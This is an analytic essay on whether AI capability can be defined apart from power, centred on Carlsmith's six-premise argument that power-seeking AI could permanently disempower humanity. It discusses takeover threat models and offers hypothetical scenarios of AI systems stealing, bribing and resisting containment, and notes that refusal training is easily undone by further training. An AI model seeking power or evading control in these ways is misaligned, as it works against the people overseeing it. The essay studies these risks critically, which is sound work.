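# Whether AI capability can be defined independently of the power it confers

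## Carlsmith's definition and the argument it serves

People who write about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often say that the danger comes from highly capable systems. A system's capability is, roughly, what it would reliably succeed in doing if someone set it to work with given tools. Power is control over people, resources and events. Someone can be highly capable and have very little power, like a brilliant military strategist in a prison cell. Yet some definitions of dangerous AI identify the capabilities that matter by whether they bring power to whoever has them, and it is an open question whether a useful definition could leave power out.

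Whether AI capability can be defined independently of power is especially important to the argument from power-seeking. According to this argument, AI agents with many different goals will find power useful and seek it, and may end up permanently taking control of the future from humanity. Joseph Carlsmith laid out the argument in six premises in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), while he worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Thorstad, a critic of the argument, still treats that version as a leading formulation in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026).

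Carlsmith starts from a loose argument that humans have remade their environment because they can plan, learn, communicate and cooperate in ways other species can't, so building agents that are much better at these things looks like playing with fire. Some writers add that humans now control the fate of chimpanzees, mainly because humans are more intelligent. He finds this comparison suggestive but "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also didn't deliberately steer human evolution, whereas people will control many aspects of how they build AI.

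Carlsmith worries about power-seeking, rather than faulty technology in general, because it creates an opponent. A reactor that melts down does terrible damage, but it doesn't work against the people cleaning it up. An AI agent seeking power to pursue its own objectives would work against the people trying to contain the damage. A system that never seeks power can also do great harm, but only with the power it already has, and it won't resist when people try to stop it.

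### The six premises

All six premises concern the period up to 2070, a date that Carlsmith chose because he and many of his readers, or their children, should expect to live to see how things turn out. Every premise after the first takes all the earlier ones as given. In plain words:

1. It becomes possible and financially feasible to build "APS systems", his name for AI systems with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. This premise is conditional on nothing else.
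2. Given premise 1, there are strong incentives to build and deploy APS systems. He counts it as an incentive even if nobody wants planning or awareness for its own sake and the cheapest route to a useful system happens to bring them along.
3. Given premises 1 and 2, it is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways, on any input they would meet in use, than to build ones that would, and that still look attractive enough to deploy. The fault has to lie in the system's objectives. His comparison is with an employee who steals from the company, as opposed to one who gives a bad presentation.
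4. Given premises 1 to 3, some deployed APS systems do meet such inputs, and they seek power in ways that have a high impact, say more than $1 trillion of damage between them. That is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina.
5. Given premises 1 to 4, some of this power-seeking grows, in aggregate, until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. Given premises 1 to 5, this disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, which means, loosely, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures realistically open to human civilisation.

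Disempowerment here means that nearly all humans permanently lose control over their future. It does not require a single machine to rule the world. Chimpanzees are disempowered even though, as Carlsmith points out, no single human rules the world.

Because each premise builds on the ones before it, Carlsmith can give each a conditional probability and multiply them. In 2021 this gave about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070, which he raised to more than 10% in May 2022. The same structure makes the definitions in premise 1 especially important. At premise 5, the reader is estimating how likely AI is to disempower humanity given that APS systems exist, that people have reasons to build them, and that some have already done a trillion dollars of damage. By then the reader has already accepted, for the sake of the estimate, that there are systems with every property in the definition of APS.

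### What "advanced capability" means

Carlsmith defines an AI system as having advanced capability if it "outperforms the best humans on some set of tasks" and those tasks are ones "which when performed at advanced levels grant significant power in today's world". His examples are scientific research, engineering, business, military and political strategy, and persuasion or manipulation. He adds hacking when he discusses the definition at more length.

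The comparison is with "the best humans", so a system that only matched a competent professional would fall short. These humans are individuals, and Carlsmith notes that outperforming the best individual workers, even by a wide margin, does not imply outperforming the best human organisations equipped with the best available technology. That technology may include AI that does what its users want. The "system" may consist of many smaller systems working together, as long as they can collectively automate the tasks more or less fully.

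The phrase "some set of tasks" makes the condition easier to meet, because a system could qualify by doing better science than any scientist while being very bad at persuasion. Read literally, a single task would be enough, though the examples are whole fields of work. How dangerous a system is still depends on which skills it has, because it must be able to use them to get power. Carlsmith imagines himself as a great hacker and poor writer who tries to gain power through journalism, and says this would make him less threatening.

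The words "grant significant power" limit which tasks count towards advanced capability. Without them, the program AlphaGo would have qualified because it beat the best human players at the board game Go, though winning at Go gives nobody much control over the world. Carlsmith uses "power" more broadly than control, to mean roughly anything that many different agents with many different aims would find useful in their environment, such as money, computing hardware, energy, skilled labour and social influence. He gives no numerical threshold for "significant" or "advanced levels". The wording also leaves open who performs the task. Military strategy might count because of the power it has given human generals or because of the power it would give an AI system, which are different claims.

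The definition also refers to "today's world", which for a report from April 2021 means the world of 2021. Carlsmith needs a fixed reference point because the power gained by performing a task can change dramatically as society and technology change. But the struggle that premise 5 describes would happen later, in a world that he expects to be much better at detecting and resisting bad behaviour by AI, partly with the help of other AI. The definition would therefore credit a system for hacking superbly by the standards of 2021, even though its success would depend on the defences of its own time.

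### Planning, awareness and opportunity

The other two conditions are agentic planning and strategic awareness. A system engages in agentic planning if it uses models of the world to make plans that serve its objectives, and then carries them out. It has strategic awareness if those models represent, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining and keeping power over humans and the real-world environment. Carlsmith says AlphaGo plans in this sense but lacks strategic awareness, because its model of the world covers only the Go board. A system with strategic awareness could answer questions such as "what would happen if I had access to more computing power" about as well as a human could, and would use the answers in its plans.

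Carlsmith does not assume that a planning system has any particular opportunities for action. One that can only answer questions may still count as an agent. A system on a well-guarded computer, with no money and no access to anything else, could therefore meet the definition of an APS system just as well as one that ran a company.

A system can be an APS system without seeking power. Carlsmith connects the two with a hypothesis called instrumental convergence, which says that if an APS system plans strategically for problematic objectives, we should by default expect it to sometimes seek power in unintended ways. He regards it as true "almost by definition" that power is useful for reaching objectives, but he treats whether a given system will seek it as an empirical question. He describes a possible exception, an AI system running an electrical grid that might scheme to send all the electricity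 to one town, against its designers' intentions, without ever considering plans that involve seeking power. He also distinguishes seeking power from gaining it. He calls gaining it "non-trivial", especially on large scales, and discusses possible obstacles, from human monitoring to the cost of semiconductor factories.

### Why this threshold

Carlsmith wanted a condition that would single out systems whose power-seeking, if any, would be worth taking seriously as a way nearly everyone could be disempowered. He thought this purpose did not require the stronger conditions that usually go with more familiar terms.

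"Superintelligence", as the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term, means an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. An APS system can fall far short of that. "Human-level AI" might mean a system that is in some generic sense as intelligent as a human, one that can do whatever a given human can do (whether average or the best is unclear), or a level of automation at which machines outdo workers at roughly everything. "AGI", short for artificial general intelligence, is even less clear. Carlsmith says it sometimes just means "the big AI thing". Some people use it as a synonym for human-level AI, and others use it for a human-like ability to learn or for a particular way of building systems. Carlsmith also complains that the usual contrast with "narrow" AI conflates the ability to learn tasks with the ability to perform them.

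He rejects "transformative AI" for a different reason. His Open Philanthropy colleague Holden Karnofsky had defined it as AI that brings about a change at least as big as the agricultural or industrial revolution. AI that disempowered all humans would meet that description. But Carlsmith is trying to forecast a transformation of this kind, so he needs a term that describes its cause rather than the transformation itself.

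Carlsmith does describe ability in a way that leaves power out. By "more intelligent than humans", he means only that a system is better at things like planning, learning, communicating, deducing and remembering. He says explicitly that he does not mean it is better at "achieving objectives". He adds that very little depends on the term, and none of the six premises uses it.

Carlsmith admits that the threshold he chose is imprecise, but he accepts this and invites readers who want something sharper to substitute their own definition, since the discussion "doesn't depend heavily on the details". He also admits that the threshold includes fairly weak systems, some of which might not be very threatening even in aggregate. He is erring on the side of "necessary" rather than "sufficient" for riskiness. He says he has yet to hear of a good capability threshold that is both, and he doubts that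 one exists.

Carlsmith warns that this leniency affects the probabilities. A low bar makes premise 1 easier to satisfy but premises 4 and 5 harder, because the systems they concern may be too weak to do what those premises describe. Even "necessary" is loose, since Carlsmith allows elsewhere that systems that are not APS systems might also seek power in unintended ways. In another footnote, he wonders whether his opening picture, in which people build agents much more intelligent than themselves, requires automating human cognitive abilities more fully than advanced capability implies.

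Carlsmith's preferred threshold, which he gives in a footnote, is stricter. It is a level of automation at which unaided machines can perform roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers, and its definition does not contain the word "power". He uses the weaker condition in the main argument because he doesn't think the threats he has in mind require automation on that scale.

Some later writers have changed Carlsmith's wording. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, lists his premises beside her own versions, which she describes as closely related but not identical. Where he has advanced capability, she has systems able to perform "many important tasks at or above human level". Her version doesn't mention power, and it requires systems only to match humans. Thorstad works from a 2025 version of the argument in which premise 1 refers to "relevantly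 powerful and agentic AI systems", a phrase Carlsmith had already used in the abstract of the original report. This premise doesn't mention tasks, and "powerful" describes the system itself. Thorstad also states the premises as unconditional claims, and notes the change. A reader who saw only these two versions might not notice that both come from the same definition.

Carlsmith rejected the term "transformative AI" because it refers to the result he wants to forecast. His own definition may have a similar problem, since it covers only systems that excel at tasks that grant power. If so, anyone who accepts premise 1 has already accepted much of what premise 5 is supposed to establish, namely that such systems could gain power over people.

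## Ability, opportunity and power

Whether Carlsmith's definition assumes what premise 5 should establish depends on what "capability" and "power" mean, and in ordinary speech the two overlap. Suppose a language model could break into a bank's computers if it were connected to them, but it runs in a locked room on a machine with no network. We could say that it can rob the bank, because it has the skill, or that it can't, because nothing it does in that room will move any money.

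Opportunity and resources are distinct from both capability and power. A system's opportunity is what its situation lets it do with its capability, which depends on its permissions, its connections and how weak the opposition is. Resources are things like money, computing hardware, official positions and allies, which an agent could lose without itself changing. The model in the locked room may be very capable, but it has no opportunity to rob anyone, no money and no control over anything.

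### What a model would do if it tried

Philosophers often analyse abilities with a conditional. For example, someone is able to swim a length of the pool if they would do so were they to try. Harding and Sharadin adapt this idea to machine learning models in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* Their account is a useful place to start because it doesn't mention power.

The simplest way to find out what a model can do is to set it a task and see if it succeeds, but one success might be luck. A program that ignores its input and picks every word at random will eventually answer any sum correctly, though nobody would say it can do arithmetic. A single failure can mislead too. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists ambiguous wording and mistakes in reading off the answer among the reasons a model might fail one item, and treats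 capability as a pattern of performance that stays stable across many similar items.

A capable model has to succeed reliably, but its reliability depends a lot on how the tester runs it. Harding and Sharadin don't want to say that a model gained a capability because someone rephrased the question. A person who can tell a Ming vase from a forgery doesn't lose that ability when the light is bad. This suggests that a model has a capability if it reliably succeeds under some conditions, and they think most people in machine learning hold something like this view.

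They reject it because a model can succeed reliably at one thing by doing another. If all the forgeries in the test happened to be shabby, someone could sort the vases correctly just by setting aside the shabby ones. Their real example is BERT, an early language model that scored highly on tests of whether a conclusion follows from some premises. Researchers later found that simple rules could largely explain its scores, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. BERT did worse on examples the researchers had built to make those rules fail.

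Harding and Sharadin therefore add a conditional. On their account, a model is able to do X if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X across the test questions whenever it tries to. A model "tries" to do X when its output is "best explained by its being directed at" X, and they don't claim that it has a will or intentions.

They also propose a behavioural test for trying. If a model is trying to do X, its output should change when the input changes in a way that matters to X, and stay the same when the input changes in a way that doesn't. For example, if a model asked for 23 + 34 is really adding, replacing 23 with 24 should change its answer, but rewording the question as "the sum of 23 and 34" should not. If the prompt also tells the model to output 57 whatever the question is, the answer to 23 + 34 will be correct, but it will still be 57 when 23 becomes 24,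 so the model wasn't adding. A tester should discard answers like this and measure how often the model succeeds on the rest. If very few answers remain, the result is unreliable.

Harding and Sharadin admit that the test has limits. In translation, almost any change to the input matters, so there is no irrelevant change to try. If two explanations predict the same outputs, no behavioural test can distinguish them, and researchers may have to examine the computation inside the model.

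Some definitions of capability do not refer to whether the model is trying. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present when a model's average score over a range of questions and prompts stays significantly above a baseline and holds up under small changes of wording. A model that knew how to build a bomb but nearly always refused to explain it would not meet this condition. The paper puts such cases in a separate category of "latent" capabilities, which the right prompt or some steering of the model can bring out.

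All of this requires separating the model from its surroundings. Harding and Sharadin define a language model as its core mathematical function, which takes a list of tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every token that could come next. They treat everything else as a background condition, including the prompt, the procedure that picks a token from the scores, any filter on the output and any software that runs the code the model writes. They regard this division as largely a convention. If testers hold some feature fixed in every evaluation, it makes sense to treat it as part of the model, and adding sufficiently elaborate scaffolding amounts to making a new model.

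On this analysis, a model has a general capability if it would reliably succeed under at least one set of these background conditions, all of which can vary freely. People who plan to use a model often want to know only what it can do where it will run. For this "deployment-specific" ability, the tester holds fixed whatever the developer controls and varies only what users can change, which is usually the prompt.

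A model can have a general ability without the deployment-specific one. Suppose a perfect filter blocks every harmful answer before anyone sees it. The model can't give anyone harmful answers in that deployment, but Harding and Sharadin say it keeps its general ability to produce them. They compare this to a vase in thick bubble wrap, which people can't break at the moment even though their general ability to break vases hasn't changed.

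A harder case is a model trained to refuse harmful requests whatever the prompt. It might succeed if it tried, but it never will try, and Harding and Sharadin think we would want to say that it has lost the ability. They could handle this by requiring that the model can do X through an action practically available to it, which for a text-only model means an output with a reasonable probability. They don't think the refusal training of real models goes this far. A little further training easily undoes the refusal training, which is a sign that it usually leaves the ability in place.

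### Ability and ableness

Political theorists have faced a similar problem. In *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987), Peter Morriss distinguishes ability, which is what someone can do in suitable conditions, from "ableness", which is what they can do in their actual conditions. A poor man has the ability to eat caviar, since he can chew and digest it, but he lacks the ableness because he can't afford it. Likewise, the model in the locked room has the ability to break into the bank but lacks the ableness. Harding and Sharadin's deployment-specific ability is close to ableness.

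Morriss also distinguishes power to, which is the power to bring something about, from power over somebody. A hermit has the power to build a house but has no power over anyone, whereas a blackmailer has power over his victim. Morriss treats power to as the more basic idea. Both matter for catastrophic risk from AI. A system that can switch off a country's electricity has the power to cause a blackout, and it also has power over people if they will obey it to keep the lights on. A system that released a deadly virus could do terrible damage without anyone obeying it. Power in the sense of control over people, resources and events covers both kinds.

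The philosopher Anthony Kenny, in *Will, Freedom and Power* (1975), warns against confusing a power with its exercise or with its vehicle. Whisky has the power to intoxicate. It exercises this power when somebody drinks it and gets drunk, and the vehicle is the alcohol it contains. An unopened bottle already has the power, so the power can't be the same as its exercise. The power is also distinct from the alcohol, although the alcohol explains it.

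People make both mistakes about AI. They confuse an ability with its exercise when they conclude that a model can't write malware because it never has, and they confuse a power with its vehicle when they measure an agent's power by counting its computer chips. The count may be a good indicator, but an agent with many chips doesn't control much if nobody will sell it the electricity to run them.

### Changing only the world

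These distinctions suggest testing an assessment of an AI system by keeping the system the same, changing only the world around it, and checking whether the assessment changes. If it does, it was at least partly about the world. An assessment of capability should stay the same, but assessments of opportunity, resources or power often won't.

The standard example in philosophy is a key that opens a front door until a locksmith replaces the lock. The key can then no longer open the door, though the key itself hasn't changed. Sydney Shoemaker used this example in 1980, and Jennifer McKitrick took it up in *A Case for Extrinsic Dispositions* (2003). A disposition is a tendency to respond in a characteristic way in certain circumstances, as a fragile glass breaks when struck. McKitrick argues that some dispositions are extrinsic, whereas philosophers had mostly assumed that all are intrinsic,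 meaning that perfect duplicates under the same laws of nature must share them. The power to open a particular door is extrinsic because a perfect copy of the key would lack it if the door had a different lock.

After the locksmith changes the lock, the key still opens locks of the old design. "Opens locks of this design" therefore passes the test that "opens this front door" fails, because it specifies the kind of lock the key needs. Whether an ability passes depends largely on how precisely one describes the task.

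Suppose the model would reliably find and exploit a certain kind of flaw in banking software if it had a command line and a network connection. It has this capability in the locked room, and it keeps it when it is copied, unaltered, onto a computer inside the bank's network. The move changes the model's opportunity. At first it has no more resources than before. If it transfers money to an account it can draw on, it gains resources, and if it can freeze customers' accounts whenever it likes, it has power over them. When the bank repairs the flaw, the statement "this model can break into this bank" may become false, but it remains true that the model would reliably find and exploit that kind of flaw under the conditions described.

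If a thief installed the model and it follows his instructions, most of the power is his. Harding and Sharadin separate what a model can do from what people can do by using it. For example, a model might be unable to create malware, while inexperienced programmers could create it with the model's help.

Harding and Sharadin's analysis of general capability passes the test because of the words "some set of background conditions". Moving a model changes the conditions it is in, but not which conditions would let it succeed. This also helps with a puzzle from the philosopher C. B. Martin, which *Extended Intelligence* (Barack and Jaegle, 2022) discusses. In the puzzle, a wire is fitted with a device that makes it go dead as soon as anyone connects it to a battery. The wire is disposed to conduct electricity, yet it would not conduct if connected. A company could similarly shut a model down whenever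 it started an attack. The model would keep its capability on Harding and Sharadin's account, because it would succeed in conditions where it wasn't shut down.

Capability is harder to separate from circumstances when a task involves other people. A chatbot that can persuade most people today might persuade hardly anyone in ten years, even if it hasn't changed, because people have got used to its tricks. Opponents also adapt in hacking and military strategy. As with the key, one can keep the capability claim true by specifying the opponents ("persuades people like those of 2026"). But a claim that specifies more of the circumstances is less useful for predicting what would happen in different ones.

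Barack and Jaegle would go further. They define intelligence as the disposition to perform tasks successfully, and they argue that it belongs to an agent together with its context, not to the agent alone, because the agent's performance generally won't carry over to a different context. They compare this to a battery, a wire and a socket, which will light any bulb screwed into the socket, but only if all three are present. If they are right, the test can't change an intelligent system's context while keeping the system the same, because the context is part of the system.

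Barack and Jaegle's own example of the battery suggests a reply. A battery can't light a bulb by itself, but even in a drawer it has a disposition to drive a current through any wire that someone attaches to it. A claim about capability that states the tools and access likewise describes a disposition. Barack and Jaegle give a good reason to distrust claims that leave those details out, but they don't show that power has to be one of them. Context, as they use the word, includes language, technology and other agents, and an agent can have all of these around it without controlling any of them.

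*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of multimodal models, shows how much a measurement can depend on the details of the test. Many tasks depend on simpler ones, so the study measures performance on a task when the model gets no help with the simpler ones, correct answers to them, or wrong answers to them. It calls all three results capabilities, although the model is the same each time and none of the results involves power.

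### Carlsmith's wide sense of power

So far, "power" has meant control. In Carlsmith's wider sense, it covers whatever many different agents would find useful in their environment. Money counts, but so does being good at planning, programming or learning new things, because these skills help with almost anything an agent might want. By this definition, general-purpose capability is itself a kind of power, so a system in a locked room gains power when it becomes a better planner, just as it would if someone gave it money.

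This gives a quick but not very useful answer to whether capability can be separated from power. The reference to an environment allows a little separation, since skill at trading shares is useless on a desert island, but planning and learning are useful nearly everywhere. Capable systems have power in the wide sense more or less by definition. People worry that these systems could gain control over people and resources, and the claim that they have or could gain power in this narrower sense needs evidence. An unnoticed shift from the wide sense to the narrow one would make an argument seem to prove much more than it does.

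### Was Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived?

The word "intelligence" can cause the same confusion. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (May 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recalls defining intelligence in a conversation as the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether this made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel concluded that he had basically defined intelligence as power, and that on his definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

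Patel considers defining intelligence as skill with abstract concepts, but intelligence in that sense seems to have little to do with who rules. He suspects that extreme power might correlate with it even less than with height. He thinks power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, though Patel thinks having lots of people like Trevithick helped Britain build an empire. He argues that training AI systems to be very good at economically valuable tasks such as coding makes them smarter in a way that isn't strongly correlated with power, though he doesn't deny that AI could seek power or that a digital mind could have whatever skills Trump has.

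If intelligence is defined as the ability to achieve goals, the definition measures something like ableness. Stalin could achieve his goals because he controlled an army, a secret police force and a party. If he had spent those years in one of his own prison camps, with the same brain, he would have achieved very few of them. Only his circumstances would have changed, so a definition that makes him less intelligent in the camp fails as a definition of intelligence.

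One way to repair the definition is to hold resources fixed and compare what people would achieve across many different situations if they all had the same starting positions, rather than their actual ones. (Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's formula for machine intelligence similarly scores every agent on the same set of environments.) Stalin's army would then not count toward his capability. He might still do quite well, since he was a shoemaker's son from Georgia who rose to lead the Soviet Union, and that took skill as well as luck. This seems like the right result, because being good at gaining power is a capability.

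Intelligence can be a strong input to power without being the only one, which could explain Patel's observation that physicists don't run the world. Suppose that power depends equally on intelligence, charisma, ambition and luck, that these are independent, and that each follows a bell curve. The most powerful person in a million would be about 4.8 standard deviations above the average in power, but typically only about 2.4 above the average in intelligence. About 8,000 people would be more intelligent than that person, even though intelligence would account for a quarter of the variation in power. These numbers are invented, and how much intelligence actually contributes is an empirical question. But the example shows that finding people of unremarkable intelligence in power is weak evidence that intelligence doesn't matter.

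A reply to Patel's post on the Effective Altruism Forum questions whether human rulers are a good guide to AI. People have to pool different talents to pursue large goals, and complicated social dynamics decide who ends up in charge. Thousands of nearly identical copies of one AI model might each combine a great physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for people, and all work towards the same goals. This is a reason to expect that capability could bring power more readily to AI systems than to individual people. But according to the reply, their success would still depend on someone giving them the opportunity.

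### Separating capability from power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, had made a similar distinction a year earlier in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They propose "unpacking intelligence into distinct underlying concepts, capability and power" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger 2025), and define power as the ability to modify one's environment. They point out that modern humans differ little biologically from ancient humans but can alter the planet's climate because of their knowledge and technology. Carlsmith makes the related point in a footnote that a single human without help or education would plausibly fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

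The distinction lets Narayanan and Kapoor break the worry about losing control of AI into two steps. Growing capability might give AI systems more power, and more power might lead to a loss of control. They think people who worry about superintelligence have mostly given up on keeping capable systems from gaining power, and instead try to make sure powerful systems have the right aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep capable systems from gaining power. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they describe a long causal chain between increases in capability and effects on society. According to the Carnegie Endowment's summary of a podcast episode, Kapoor has also argued that even capable systems need human and institutional choices to wield power in the real world.

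Separating the concepts doesn't show that the causal link between them is weak. Someone who expected capable systems to gain power easily could accept both of Narayanan and Kapoor's definitions and disagree with them only about what would happen. Narayanan and Kapoor's definition of power is also ambiguous, because it contains the word "ability". In Morriss's sense, the model in the locked room already has the ability to modify a bank's records and so has power, but if "ability" means ableness, the model doesn't have that power yet. Narayanan and Kapoor must mean something closer to ableness, since they hope to stop capable systems from acquiring power.

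*When discussing AI risks talk about capabilities* recommends saying "capabilities" or "competence" instead of "intelligence", partly because people associate intelligence with consciousness. That avoids one confusion, but it doesn't help anyone who then defines capability as success in getting what one wants from whatever position one starts in.

Carlsmith avoids Patel's problem because by intelligence he means cognitive abilities such as planning, not success in achieving objectives. He accepts that intelligence has more than one dimension, but he thinks it can still be compared, just as a mansion can be preferable to a shack although many things make a house good to live in. On this definition, Stalin would be as good at planning in the camp as in the Kremlin, at least on the day he arrived. But premise 1 relies instead on advanced capability, whose definition does mention power.

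## Whether the definition makes the argument circular

A definition can mention power without making the argument that uses it circular. The definition of "poison" mentions harm to living things, but a chemist who classifies a powder as a poison hasn't shown that it will harm anyone. Someone who calls Carlsmith's argument circular could mean any of four faults. Two terms might be defined by each other. A definition might make a premise true whatever the world is like. An explanation might be empty, such as saying that a pill makes people drowsy because it has the power to do so. Or a word might change its meaning between premises. An argument can have one of these faults without the others, so ruling out one doesn't rule out the rest.

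Circularity between the definitions is the easiest kind to rule out. The definitions would be circular if "advanced capability" meant skill at tasks that bring power, and "power" meant whatever advanced capability brings. Carlsmith's wide definition of power mentions neither AI nor advanced capability. Skill at planning is an example of power in that wide sense, but the definition doesn't depend on it.

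The wording of the definition also raises a smaller circularity problem. A system has "advanced" capability if it outperforms the best humans at tasks that grant power when performed at "advanced" levels. If "advanced levels" meant the levels that systems with advanced capability reach, we would need to know which systems those were before we could pick out the tasks. The definition avoids this problem if "advanced levels" means levels that are very high by human standards. But on that reading, Carlsmith picks out tasks by the power they give highly skilled people, which does not establish how much power the same tasks would give a machine.

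### True by definition

A sentence is true by definition if denying it leads to a contradiction, such as a married bachelor. To test whether premise 5 is true by definition, we can try to describe a world in which premises 1 to 4 are true and premise 5 is false.

Suppose that by 2060 many banks have put APS systems in charge of trading because they are profitable. Developers have found it much harder to build safe systems than ones that merely look attractive. Some of the systems steal from pension funds and bribe officials to get more power, causing $1.2 trillion of damage. Investigators trace the money, governments shut the systems down, and people stay in control of the world. This scenario may be unlikely, but it is logically consistent, so premise 5 doesn't follow from the definition of an APS system. It doesn't follow from the trillion dollars of damage in premise 4 either. Carlsmith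 cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States alone about $16 trillion, and humanity didn't lose control of its future.

Premise 1 isn't true by definition. It predicts that people will be able to build and afford APS systems, and defining a kind of machine doesn't make it possible to build one.

By definition, every APS system outperforms the best humans at one or more tasks that granted significant power in 2021, so a system that is superhuman only at Go doesn't qualify. Accepting premise 1 therefore means accepting that APS systems will have skills relevant to power, but it doesn't require accepting that any system could use those skills to gain control over people, let alone over everyone.

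### Three definitions of dangerous capability

How much remains to be shown about power depends on the definition of a dangerously capable system. Three possible definitions are:

- The disempowerment definition, on which a system is dangerously capable if it is able to disempower humanity.
- Carlsmith's definition, on which it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that grant significant power in today's world.
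- The full-automation definition, on which unaided machines can do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers. Carlsmith prefers this stricter threshold.

The disempowerment definition makes the step from capability to power trivial, since a system that is able to disempower humanity could do so. The argument is still valid, but premise 1 becomes much harder to establish, because it is now a prediction that people will be able to build systems that could defeat everyone else. Forecasters would have to ask whether such a system could get money and computers, whether people would notice in time, and how good the world's defences would be, which are questions they would otherwise have faced at premise 5.

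The definition is also hard to apply, because "able" could refer to ability (what a system could do in suitable conditions) or ableness (what it can do in actual conditions). If it means ability, almost any system would qualify, since even a fairly weak chatbot could disempower humanity if every government agreed to obey it. If it means ableness, better security at the world's banks and laboratories might disqualify a system that hadn't itself changed. Even then, premise 5 wouldn't be quite certain, because a system able to take over everything might seek only a large sum of money.

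Carlsmith's own definition doesn't by itself establish that a system could disempower nearly everyone. The best human persuaders and strategists have never disempowered all of humanity, so doing somewhat better than they do isn't obviously enough. We also need to assume that the tasks would bring power to an AI system as well as to people, that they would still do so in a later and better-defended world, and that the power would grow from "significant" to overwhelming. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) similarly names two further premises needed to argue from power-seeking to catastrophic risk: that developers will find it difficult to reliably remove AI agents' default tendencies before deployment, and that superhuman agents seeking power could do catastrophic harm.

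The full-automation definition doesn't mention power, yet anything that meets it also has advanced capability in Carlsmith's sense. If machines can do roughly any task better than people, they can do scientific research, engineering, hacking and persuasion better, and some of these tasks grant significant power in today's world. The only assumption about power here is that such tasks exist, which hardly anyone would deny.

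The reasoning works only if "better than human workers" means better than the best of them, and if the exceptions allowed by "roughly any task" don't include every task that grants power. Serving as an elected president might be an exception, since the law reserves that job for people, but chemistry presumably isn't. The full-automation definition also describes what machines in general can do, whereas advanced capability is a property of a system, though Carlsmith lets a system consist of many smaller ones. And full automation doesn't guarantee planning or strategic awareness, the other two properties of an APS system.

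Advanced capability doesn't imply full automation, because a program that outperformed every human hacker but couldn't run a kitchen would have the first without the second. Full automation also doesn't guarantee disempowerment, though it may make it more likely. Carlsmith expects that AI systems seeking power would find automated factories, laboratories and weapons much easier to control than ones that need human labour.

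Researchers can ask experts about full automation without mentioning power, but that doesn't make the question precise. Carlsmith reports the probabilities that experts surveyed in 2017 gave for two developments by 2066. For machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, they gave a median of more than 30% or more than 50%, depending on how the researchers asked. For the "full automation of labor", they gave 3% or 10%. Carlsmith calls their views notably inconsistent and doesn't put much weight on the numbers.

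A weaker definition could also leave out power, for example by requiring a system to outperform people at 90% of the tasks on some long list. Meeting that definition would not guarantee advanced capability. Suppose the list has 1,000 tasks, 30 of which grant significant power. A system that outperforms people at 900 of the tasks might not outperform them at any of those 30. It would have to outperform them at 971 tasks for the count alone to guarantee that at least one of those tasks grants significant power.

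So an argument that uses a weaker neutral threshold also needs a bridging premise, which is that systems that pass the threshold will outperform the best humans at some tasks that grant power. This could easily be true, since a system that is good at hundreds of varied tasks is probably good at many others. But it is an empirical claim, and someone could reject it while accepting the rest of the argument.

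### Using power to pick out the tasks

Someone defending Carlsmith could reply that the word "power" is in his definition only to identify the tasks he has in mind. In his 1970 lectures, published as *Naming and Necessity*, the philosopher Saul Kripke distinguished between using a description to fix what a word refers to and using it to give the word's meaning. Suppose we introduce the word "metre" for the length of a particular stick in Paris at a particular time. The description picks out the length, but "one metre" doesn't mean "whatever length that stick has". If someone had heated the stick beforehand, it would have been longer than a metre.

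We could treat power the same way. We use it to draw up a list of Carlsmith's examples, from scientific research to hacking. Then we drop the word and say that a system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at something on the list. Carlsmith's phrase "today's world" ties the list to one time, just as the definition of the metre uses the stick's length at a particular time. If all important software is unbreakable by 2060 and hacking no longer gives anyone power, hacking stays on the list, as a metre remains the same length when the stick shrinks.

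This reply works if the list is complete, but Carlsmith gives only examples of the tasks he means. Anyone deciding whether designing computer chips or leading a religious movement counts has to ask whether it grants significant power. The items on the list are also very broad. Persuasion includes both convincing a president to start a war and convincing a child to eat vegetables, and it is hard to say which kind matters without mentioning power again.

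The same choice arises in *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database and classification of risks from AI. It describes some capabilities as dangerous because they can be used to "threaten security or exercise control over humans", and its examples include manipulation, political strategy and knowledge of social dynamics. The repository could keep the examples and delete the reason, but the reason would be needed to decide whether to add an unfamiliar skill found in a new kind of system.

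Kripke also pointed out that someone who uses the stick to define the metre knows, without measuring it, that the stick is a metre long at that time. This is harmless for the metre, because we can choose any length as our unit. But someone who has chosen a list of tasks because they grant power may feel sure that the tasks do grant it, and forget that this was a judgement about the world that could have been wrong. Once the definition no longer mentions power, "these tasks grant power" is an ordinary claim that needs evidence, and so is the further claim that they would grant power to an AI system.

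### Opium and the survival of the fittest

In Molière's play *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), a candidate in a mock medical examination explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", which is just a power to put people to sleep. This answer has some content, since it implies that the opium caused the sleep rather than something else, such as the late hour. But it doesn't explain how opium works.

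Some explanations of how AI could gain power come close to being circular. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, ask why AI systems that seek power might succeed in getting it. One of their answers is that the systems may be highly capable at tasks "useful for gaining power", which they suggest calling "supercapability". By itself, this would be like the candidate's answer about opium. But they also mention running sophisticated misinformation campaigns, developing new military technologies and making money on the stock market, and these examples begin to explain how a system might gain power.

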